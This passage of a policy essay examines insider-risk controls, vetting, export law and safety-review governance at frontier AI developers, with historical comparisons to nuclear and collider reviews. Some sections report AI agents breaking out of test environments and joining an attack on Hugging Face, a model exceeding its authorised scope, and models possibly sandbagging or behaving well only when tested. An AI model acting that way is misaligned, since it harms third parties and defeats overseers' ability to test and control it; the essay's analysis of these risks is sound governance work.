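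Developers must also send California a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's definition of an incident covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If an employee copied a leading model for a foreign government and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report it under that definition. Europe's code is stricter and requires signatories to report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days. Since nobody outside the companies knows how many insider cases there have been, California would learn more by adopting the European definition than by asking for more summaries.

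### Federal help for companies that want it

In the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to put the resulting requirements into its contracts. The framework is to cover insider threats and other workforce risks, as well as theft, tampering and weak supply chains. Developers that sell to the armed forces could therefore face rules on their staff that don't apply to developers with only commercial customers. The act doesn't give private companies access to government investigators or their records, which is the help the SL5 Task Force most wants.

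President Trump moved towards offering that help on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly, but one paragraph requires the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks together and improving security at data centres.

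The memorandum requires agencies to develop partnerships but does not require any partnership to include vetting. It also does not specify whether officials would themselves investigate employees, search government files for a list of names, or only advise a company on its own procedure. A name search might expose a known contact of a foreign intelligence service within days, whereas a full investigation would bring back the delays that make clearances so unpopular. The memorandum provides no money, and all its provisions are subject to existing law.

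Some companies may be reluctant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the same memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A developer in such a dispute would have to think hard before giving the government details of its researchers' debts and families. Foreign employees would have even more reason to worry, because the same government decides on their visas.

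The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October 2026. They don't have to announce the partnerships or report publicly on them, so silence would be weak evidence that none exist. Anthropic's 19 October update to its security roadmap added goals for the physical security of data centres but didn't mention federal help with vetting. The public roadmap deliberately leaves out some details, so this omission is also weak evidence.

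A few days before the deadline, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with access to personnel files could check whether a company vets the people it claims to vet, which no outsider does now. However, the accord is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

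### Export law inside the office

A company that wants to vet its staff more strictly has to make sure its checks comply with older laws. Under American export controls, if an employee of a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, even in the same office, this counts as an export to the colleague's country. Such a "deemed export" may need a licence.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains why this affects AI developers even when no rule controls the model as a whole. A model can generate controlled information on demand. Someone who tests whether Heron can help design a weapon is trying to make it produce such information. If she is a foreign citizen on a work visa, an answer that contains it might amount to an illegal export, and the company can't know in advance whether the model will give one. The government can also control a model directly, as it briefly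 did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used two of its models.

Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have for decades handled deemed exports through technology control plans, which record who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security argues that AI developers should adapt this model. They would have to log what people ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce a dangerous document on request, which a record of opened files would not capture.

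The screening would depend on each person's access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or run tests on weapons or hacking would answer questions about their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or business interests there. The few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would get the most thorough review, including continuous vetting. Heron's biologist would finally get a serious check, because the screening would cover what a person can obtain from the model as well as whether she can copy it.

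In some cases, the rules for military technology already let a company screen people for "substantive contacts" with particular countries instead of disqualifying them for their nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality and probably more accurate. A researcher who left China at 15 and has no ties there poses a different risk from one who spends every summer advising a company in Shanghai.

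Screening an employee doesn't replace a licence where one is required. Each application covers one person and includes a CV, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Chinese citizens have no general exception, and the policy is to refuse them licences for military technology. Just Security therefore expects developers to keep some employees out of certain weapons tests while letting them use the model for other purposes.

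The deemed-export rule leaves a large gap in protection against spies because it doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States, whom export law treats like citizens. Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, is a permanent resident, so a plan that dealt only with foreign persons would not have covered him. Nor would it have covered any American citizen recruited by a foreign service. A developer that has to build the system anyway should ask the contact questions of everyone with the same access, which would also make it easier to answer a complaint of discrimination.

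### The right to read one's own file

California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, has a law that complicates some background checks. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report.

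This is plainly a good rule for ordinary jobs, but for a job with access to model weights it means a spy can find out what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking candidates for foreign influence at all, because they can't share a counter-intelligence assessment with the person it concerns.

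Just Security suggests two ways round this. Under a partnership like those in NSPM-11, the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation on access. Or Congress could override the state's procedures for a short list of sensitive AI jobs. Either would help to catch a spy, but most of the people whom a screen flags are loyal, which is a reason to let them see the report. An innocent explanation or a case of mistaken identity is often easy to prove once someone knows the accusation.

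The Department of Energy's programme for nuclear staff offers people who lose their certification a hearing before a judge. If an agency quietly advised against an AI researcher, she would have nothing comparable and might never learn why she had been moved to another project. If Congress overrides the California law, it should require some independent appeal in exchange.

The disclosure rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it already suspects someone of misconduct. Once Google had found Ding's uploads, it could have investigated him without warning him. The rules only make it harder to screen people against whom there is no evidence yet, most of whom deserve the protection. The law doesn't stop a company from limiting access, requiring a second person's approval or reading its own logs.

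### What a developer could report about its own staff

Most of these rules require a developer to describe its controls without showing whether they work. Delaney and colleagues published a fuller list in April 2026, meant for reports that would satisfy California, New York and the EU together. On people, a developer would report:

- how it checks candidates for high-risk jobs before hiring them
- cases in which employees or contractors broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm
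- how it identifies and deals with worrying behaviour, and how many people it flagged
- roughly how many people can question an internal model, retrain it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with weaker safeguards
- whether it logs all use of internal models and searches the logs for odd patterns
- the results of test attacks that assume an insider is working with a foreign intelligence service

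A developer would update the report within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its case for safety, and otherwise every three months. It would also have to explain any omissions. This is valuable because readers could then tell whether a company left out contractors because none had access to its model weights or because it had never counted them.

Delaney and colleagues would count a low number of flagged employees in a developer's favour if it vets people thoroughly. But a company that never checks its staff will also flag nobody, so this number is as hard to interpret as the nuclear programmes' removal rates. A regulator would learn more from the test attacks, because the testers know how many hostile requests there were and can count how many got through.

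Developers publish only a small part of their access controls and vetting practices. Anthropic has disclosed the most, including its main controls, the share of internal traffic it monitors, several incidents involving staff and contractors, and the kinds of insider it can't stop. Neither its scaling policy nor its roadmap discloses how many people can access the model weights or use a version without safeguards, what checks those people go through, or how many have lost access after a warning sign. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't disclose this information either. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

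They would put the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because describing what the monitors look for would help someone avoid them. Confidentiality is sensible for monitoring methods and vetting criteria, but less convincing for simple totals. A thief would gain almost nothing from learning whether 60 or 3,000 people can access a model's weights, while for everyone else that is probably the most informative number a developer could publish.

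## Who decides on the first tests

A developer can publish how many people have access to its models without saying who may order the first run of a new one. Someone must make that decision before anyone knows what the model can do, and the people who understand the model best usually want to go ahead. Physicists and nuclear engineers have faced the same difficulty and handled it in different ways.

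### Whether the bomb would burn the sky

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. If the blast forced two nitrogen nuclei together, the reaction would release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world.

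Robert Oppenheimer took this concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theorists, recalled working on the problem and finding the reaction incredibly unlikely. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb and decided to continue work on their own while they tried to quantify the risk.

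Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. Their report with C. Marvin, LA-602, dates from 1946, according to the Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences. That was after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, although Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test.

The report compares the rate at which nuclear reactions heat the air with the rate at which hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes. If the losses are always larger than the gains, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists didn't know a number, they chose one that made ignition more likely, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. The losses were still larger. At extreme temperatures they fell to about 1.6 times the gains, but no planned bomb could heat enough air that far. According to the summary in Inside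 Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then another form of energy loss would have stopped the reaction.

Compton's part in the decision is less reassuring. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no probability estimate that could produce such a figure. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, so Kent infers that Compton did say it and thought a risk of that size was about the most he could accept in wartime.

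With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If Buck's account is right, one official chose that limit privately. Nobody outside the project could object, because the question was secret.

Everyone who checked the calculation was also working on the bomb. The one real strength of this arrangement was that Teller, who had raised the alarm, picked the man who did the detailed work and put his own name to the result. Its worst feature was that Compton, who had the power to stop the test, may not have read the analysis that was supposed to justify it. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's own calculations or Konopinski's much better ones.

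### Reviewers with a machine to run

In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government laboratory on Long Island, started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Critics feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical tiny lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself and, over many years, consume the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), the public heard of this through an exchange in *Scientific American* in 1999. Readers wrote in about black holes, and the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to reassure them, brought up strangelets himself, though he called a disaster implausible.

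Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists to review the danger. One was Wilczek, who had already published his conclusion. Another, Wit Busza, led one of the experiments planned for the collider. A third, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question "absurd" during the review and said that ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation.

The panel found the theoretical case against a disaster convincing on its own, but it also had evidence from the Moon. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and heavy nuclei from space have been striking it at enormous speeds for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably have been destroyed by now.

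Kent calculated that, on one set of cautious assumptions, this evidence ruled out only risks above about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten years. The panel had described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel refined its calculation to about 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the description. Both figures are upper limits on the risk, which may well be zero. But with six billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 100,000 still allows for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Johnson notes that American regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

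As Kent understood it, the government had authorised the collider partly based on the original version. He knew of no attempt to get a new authorisation after the revision, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. Johnson adds that Brookhaven later upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

The judge Richard Posner argued that the four reviewers had strong motives to let the experiments go ahead. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) defends them on the grounds that the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and that physicists enjoy challenging one another's work. This is partly true. A team connected with CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, reviewed RHIC at about the same time, and each group found a serious flaw in the other's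 argument. But both groups declared the collider safe, and CERN was planning a similar experiment. Reviewers who have never worked together can still share an interest in seeing such experiments go ahead.

CERN used similar panels for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article by Johnson, reports that CERN presented the first panel as independent, although one of its six members worked at CERN. In 2003 that panel accepted that the LHC might produce tiny black holes but argued that they would evaporate at once. The next year two physicists, including one who had helped establish the theory of black hole evaporation, called evaporation an open question, so CERN needed a better argument that the collider was safe.

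In 2007 CERN set up a second group, whose five members all came from its own theory division. A revised version of the group's report no longer mentioned one member's link to CERN. The laboratory never formally answered Otto Rössler, a scientist from outside particle physics who had calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth within about five years. Instead, it got comments from a German physicist and put them on a website about its environmental record. Rössler's argument may well have deserved rejection, since two journals had turned it down, but a reader who wanted to know why was unlikely to look on that website.

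Neither collider has caused a disaster, and the reviewers were very probably right. But that doesn't show that the reviews were good, because a careless review of a safe machine would have had the same outcome. Survival is also unusual evidence, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

Kent mainly wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate long before the machine is ready. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* describes a way to organise this, in which one team makes the case for safety and a second looks for flaws in it. AI developers could adopt this at once by letting the people they already employ to attack models also attack the argument for running a test.

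American courts offered little help. Johnson explains that the government is immune from most lawsuits, and the main exception doesn't cover an agency's judgement about whether its own experiment is safe enough. The exception also allows only for compensation after the harm, which is useless if the experiment destroys the planet. He proposes letting judges review these decisions without deferring to the agency. A private AI company doesn't have this immunity, but a plaintiff can't ask a judge to stop the test of a model nobody outside the company knows about.

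The physicists also had evidence that AI developers lack. They understood the laws of nuclear reactions well, and collisions similar to the collider's had been happening naturally on the Moon for billions of years. There is no comparable natural evidence about large language models. A committee that reviews a new model has to rely on earlier models and scores from training, so it has more reason than Brookhaven's panel did to look for members who will disagree.

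### How the Energy Department starts a nuclear plant

The Department of Energy's Order 425.1D sets out a procedure for starting a new nuclear facility, or restarting one after a long shutdown. It deals with known dangers, such as a faulty alarm or an operator who hasn't learned the emergency drill. The contractor that runs the facility must first declare the facility ready and have its own team check. A team from the department then reviews it again. The reviewers inspect equipment, read procedures, interview operators and watch them practise.

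Reviewers may not assess work they are responsible for, and the team's leader normally comes from outside the office that manages the facility. The team decides which faults the contractor must correct before starting and which can wait. A named official then authorises or refuses the start.

The department used these reviews before reopening the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for nuclear waste in New Mexico that closed after a fire and a radiation leak in February 2014. The reviewers found faults that the people in charge had missed or not dealt with, and the contractor had to correct them before the plant began storing waste again in January 2017. This doesn't show that the reviews prevented another accident.

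| Review | Who sat | Who chose them | Who could refuse | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | Physicists on the bomb project | The project | Compton and his superiors | None |
| RHIC, 1999 | Four university physicists | The laboratory's director | The director and the Energy Department | Outside the laboratory's staff, but with an interest in the work |
| LHC, 2003 | Six physicists, one from CERN | CERN's director-general | CERN | Partial |
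| LHC, 2008 | Five physicists from CERN | CERN's management | CERN | None claimed |
| Readiness reviews | The contractor's team, then the department's | The contractor and the department | A named official | Reviewers can't check their own work |

The department is not neutral either, because it owns the plants and wants them to run, but its procedure requires someone other than the operator to inspect them. The physicists' panels considered whether a disaster was possible at all, while readiness reviewers check whether the specific equipment and staff are ready now. That is closer to what an AI developer needs to know before it lets a new model try to break into a test computer.

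### Who decides at AI companies

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, examines what a model can do, judges whether the safeguards are strong enough and recommends what to do next. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept a risk against the group's advice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that the framework also applies to important agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

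OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can review these decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was briefly a member, but since September 2024 all its members have been directors who don't run the company. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs it. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns, which is a stronger power to refuse than Brookhaven's reviewers had. The six companies that signed the White House accord have also agreed in principle to have a board committee.

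Under the policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, co-founder Jared Kaplan, decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Giving a named person this duty makes people less likely to assume that someone else is checking, but Kaplan's large stake in the company means he is not independent of it.

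Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a wider Google compliance council as examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer helps lead the Responsibility and Safety Council. These leaders have the authority to stop a project, but they are also responsible for its success.

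These committees mostly judge a model after someone has tested it. None of the three companies' frameworks assigns a committee to approve the early test itself. A research manager probably makes that decision, perhaps on the same afternoon that training finishes. That is fine for most models, but if a model may be able to break out of its test environment, the riskiest hours could be over before the committee meets.

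### When nobody asks the committee

A committee also can't refuse a test it hasn't heard about. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint deployment safety board to review major models before they reached the public. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

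Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, describes two further disputes. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them. In the second, Altman reportedly told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department didn't think a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go to the safety board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that idea.

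These accounts come largely from one side of the dispute that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, before he returned a few days later. A law firm later investigated and concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. The India test is better established, because Microsoft admitted it. There is no public evidence that any of these episodes harmed a user.

The complaint in each of these cases is that a decision bypassed the safety board. The board never examined a model and misjudged it, so better experts on the board would have made no difference. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor.

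A technical lock would help more than a stricter rule. If a developer's systems cannot load a new model without a code that the committee holds, a manager in a hurry has to ask the committee for it. Anthropic's temporary block on Claude Mythos Preview was similar to such a lock. Microsoft's test would have needed a lock that worked across both companies, because OpenAI had already given Microsoft the model.

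### A board for models that stay inside

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed a fuller system in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025). Each company would have two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and policy staff would test a model before wider internal use, apply the limits on access and report its findings. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read that report and decide whether the company may use the model, who gets access and for what purpose.

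The board's members would preferably be outside experts. If models became a matter of national security, they might be government officials, who could require background checks or clearances before anyone got access. Its work would continue after approval. It could:

- look at patterns of internal use every day
- audit who has access, especially after a near miss or when someone discovers a new ability
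- order an outside assessment
- hear concerns from staff

Access would narrow as models became more capable. Security researchers with clearance might get full use of a model while the sales team got none. The company could also limit how much of its critical code a model may write without review. Apollo's researchers borrowed part of this approach from chemical regulation. An American manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical before full approval has to state the maximum number of people who will receive it and the maximum number who may be exposed to it. No AI developer publishes a comparable number for a new internal model, although the disclosure would need only one line.

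The proposal requires extra measures only when a model's test results cross a threshold that the company set in advance. This keeps the burden low for companies whose models show no dangerous abilities, but it relies on the tests being accurate. Apollo's researchers acknowledge that a model pursuing hidden goals might deliberately do badly on them, so they would test for that first. A model good enough at hiding its abilities could pass this test too.

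The proposal has the same gap as the national project that Hastings-Woodhouse designed, because the board bases its decision on results that the testing team has already collected by running the model. In the case of the invented model Heron, the twenty testers could start work before the board had met. A simple fix would be for the board to approve the conditions of the early test in advance, such as the number of testers, the computers and the connections, and let the company choose the date.

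The other weakness is who appoints the board. Apollo's researchers concede in a footnote that an outside board can fail if others can overrule or disband it, citing OpenAI's directors, most of whom lost their seats after dismissing Altman. Brookhaven's reviewers had a milder form of this problem, since the laboratory's director chose all four. Fixed terms and a public statement whenever a company overrules its board would help, though the company could still choose agreeable people at the start. Government members would be harder to remove, but they would bring the government's own interest in getting the model quickly.

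### Decisions to stop in 2026

Companies stopped or delayed work on several powerful models in 2026, which is better evidence than any organisational chart. Anthropic's day of restricted testing for Mythos Preview in February is the clearest case of a review before general internal use. Anthropic's own research leaders made the decision, much as at Los Alamos, but they at least had a recommendation from the people who had run the tests.

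OpenAI's decisions came later in the life of its models. On 20 July it disclosed that it had paused an internal deployment, so staff or systems had already been using the model. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's framework, and that it had halted internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter security requirements. Like a readiness review, this rule made permission depend on conditions that someone could check.

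The last decision was probably the most expensive. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was not treating safety review as a formality when it gave up a planned product over its own test results. But these decisions came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so they may be better evidence of how it behaves after a serious incident than of how its committees normally work.

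Outsiders can count a committee's visible refusals more easily than its bad approvals. If the committee approves ten risky tests and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside hears of them. To judge the committee fairly, an outsider would need to see its approvals and the reasons for them. This is one argument for evaluators who work inside the company but are employed by someone else.

### When the model breaks in

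Access controls and vetting mostly address disloyal or careless people, but in the test incidents of 2026 the models took the harmful actions. This happened in Anthropic's three misconfigured evaluations and in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined that attack. Nobody has suggested that a disloyal employee arranged any of these incidents.

More thorough vetting would therefore not have prevented these incidents. The engineers who set up the tests could have passed every check in the Human Reliability Program and still made the same mistakes. Having fewer testers would not have helped much either, because a single badly configured environment can cause an incident. It would have been more useful for someone who hadn't built the environment to check it before anyone loaded the model.

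As a hypothetical example, if 1 test in 100 has a serious set-up fault, a company that runs 200 tests a year has about an 87% chance of at least one such fault. If an independent check finds four out of five of these faults, the chance that one gets through falls to about 33%. That is still high, so the company also needs limits on what the model can do when a fault gets through, and someone watching who can stop the test.

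A readiness review for Heron's first hacking test might take a day. The team would declare the test environment ready. Two engineers from another group would then use ordinary software, instead of Heron, to try to reach systems outside it. They would confirm that the logs worked and ask the person on duty to shut everything down while they watched. They would list any faults to be corrected before the test. The official who gave permission would not be responsible for Heron's launch date.

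Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, suggest going further and treating the model itself as an insider. They argue that an organisation gives both employees and models access to things it values, so some methods for managing one may work for the other. They don't claim that models have human motives.

Methods for vetting staff could also be applied to AI models, both before and after deployment. Before a company deploys a model, its documentation could serve as a CV, and test results could take the place of an interview. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep a register of past misconduct, like a criminal record. After deployment, the company would monitor the model for unusual behaviour and give staff a confidential way to report concerns about it, as they could about a colleague. It would also have to stop the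 model from gradually gaining more access than its work requires.

Comparing models to employees is most useful for deciding when to test. Martin and Mercer argue that a model, like an employee, can change after a company begins to trust it, because of new data, altered instructions or outside interference. A company that tests a model once and then keeps updating it repeats what Brookhaven did when it upgraded its collider without a new assessment. Companies should test a model again after each substantial change, as in continuous vetting.

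In some ways models are easier to vet than people. A company can run the same test on a model thousands of times, which it can't do with a job applicant. Repetition also helps with the base-rate problem, because it can reveal behaviour that appears only once in several hundred attempts. But it doesn't help if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Martin and Mercer also point out that experts know even less about warning signs in models than in people.

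They also suggest having models from different suppliers check one another's work, as colleagues do. Two copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults, so a second copy is no more independent than the doctor and the physicist who checked a printout against the same wrong chart. Models from different companies probably share fewer faults, though they may still share some because they are trained on much of the same text.

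People still have to build, correct and supervise the models. Martin and Mercer draw attention to a group that most vetting schemes neglect, the people who fine-tune AI systems by rating answers and writing examples. Many of them are poorly paid gig workers, and the companies know very little about their values. A company that vets its engineers but not these workers leaves out some of the people who decide how the model will behave. Checking tens of thousands of them thoroughly would be impractical, but a developer could vet the few who work on its most powerful models and test each batch of their work for signs of tampering.

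## What the controls cost in speed and talent

Access controls and vetting take up working time and can drive away people an organisation needs. AI companies have published very little about the size of either effect. The best measurements come from other fields, where governments tightened the rules suddenly and researchers could compare the years before and after.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

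After the anthrax letters, Congress restricted who could handle the most dangerous pathogens and made laboratories register and secure them. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for effects on anthrax and Ebola research by counting papers, authors and collaborations before and after 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws didn't cover and that commonly causes hospital infections. If research on all three became more expensive, the laws could not be the only reason.

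Scientists published more papers on anthrax and Ebola after the laws than before, because the government was spending far more money on the subject. But each million dollars produced fewer papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives these averages:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
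| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues say the cost per paper rose two to five times for the regulated pathogens. That is roughly the raw change, but papers on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new rules, also became about 50% more expensive. After adjusting for this, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

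The same laws applied to both pathogens, so something else must explain the large difference between them. Ebola researchers already worked in a few laboratories with the strictest safety rules, where extra security may have changed less. Funding for anthrax research may also have arrived faster than scientists could use it well.

Morse, who works at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, adds that the study didn't account for the kind of research people were doing. A vaccine trial in monkeys costs far more than growing bacteria in a dish, and may still produce only one paper. He also mentions that universities were making scientists pay more of their salaries from grants, but this change should have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers too. The laws probably made research more expensive, but 3.7 times looks more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

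The effect on people is also uncertain. New scientists entered the field after 2002 and many soon left, which didn't happen in research on *Klebsiella*. The rules may have driven them out, or they may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. A few prominent scientists announced that they would give up this research rather than comply.

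Surveys give a better idea of which rules scientists disliked. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of those surveyed said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Others complained about paperwork and counting samples. Yet in a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, and respondents considered the FBI's check on individuals the most effective part of the rules. People who had left the field were presumably not asked, but those who stayed seem to have minded the background check much less than the building work and the forms. An AI developer that adopted the draft SL5 standard might likewise find that shielded rooms and code approvals slowed research far more than vetting did.

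### Inventions that nobody could discuss

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, in fields that included radar, codes and synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied how the orders affected firms and later inventions. A firm that received an order could not obtain its patent or disclose the invention without permission, and it could not appeal. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but the other three had to agree before it was lifted. On 30 November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the orders.

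Gross first compared firms that had received at least one secrecy order. Those with a larger share of their inventions under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Most of the effect came from small firms and firms without a government research contract.

He then used the fact that secrecy ended for everyone on about the same date. An invention from 1940 or 1941 waited about two and a half years longer for its patent than similar inventions that weren't secret, while one from 1945 waited hardly any longer. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940, after comparing each with non-secret patents in the same field and year. The gap was largest for follow-up inventions filed three or four years later, then faded.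 Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, but not permanently.

Thousands of other applications that officials reviewed but decided not to make secret show no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy itself caused the loss. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because a firm can stop filing but keep inventing. Gross thinks firms are less likely to have done this, since large firms could do it most easily and they reacted least.

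The orders seem to have kept ideas out of print. New technical words from the secret patents were rare in books and other patents until 1945, when their use suddenly rose. This doesn't show whether spies learned of the inventions. Gross's analysis also leaves out Manhattan Project patents, and that project's secrets reached the Soviet Union without appearing in any book.

Wartime secrecy orders are more like a law classifying AI research than a company's own rules. A developer that hides its training methods can still sell the resulting model, but firms under wartime orders often had to keep the product off the market too. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in DuPont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946.

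Gross also found no detectable loss of follow-up work for firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers. Secrecy may therefore reduce follow-up work much less when the people who need an idea can still get it.

### Groves and the weekly meeting

The Manhattan Project had a long dispute about how access controls affected the work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted each person to know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. He argued in his memoirs that this saved time as well as protecting secrets, because it made people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity about other people's problems.

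At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists from every part of the laboratory heard about one another's progress and difficulties. Groves considered it a serious security risk but tolerated it. He kept much stricter divisions between Los Alamos and the project's other sites than within the laboratory.

After the war, Leo Szilard told Congress that the Manhattan Project's compartmentation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because people who each held part of the evidence could not put it together. He did not oppose all secrecy, and had organised the physicists' voluntary secrecy around 1940. Nobody can check his figure, because we don't know how long the project would have taken without compartmentation. Szilard was also hostile to Leslie Groves, the project's director, because Groves had once tried to have him interned as an enemy alien.

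The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for, and completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they began working nights, invented better methods, and completed nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast. Knowing the purpose can't explain all of the improvement, since Feynman took charge of the group at about the same time and the soldiers were also gaining experience. Feynman also enjoyed telling a good story and may have embellished this one.

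Feynman described a more dangerous effect at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers there didn't know that storing too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, because the Army hadn't told them what it was for. He had to explain the physics before they could store it safely. Engineers at an AI developer could similarly build an unsafe test environment if they don't know that the model it will hold is unusually good at breaking out.

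Groves was probably right that most people on a huge project don't need to know most of it, but Oppenheimer was probably also right that the people solving the hardest problems together need to share what they know. A developer could follow both by thoroughly vetting all of those researchers and putting them in one compartment where they can talk freely. But a spy in that group would hear everything, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

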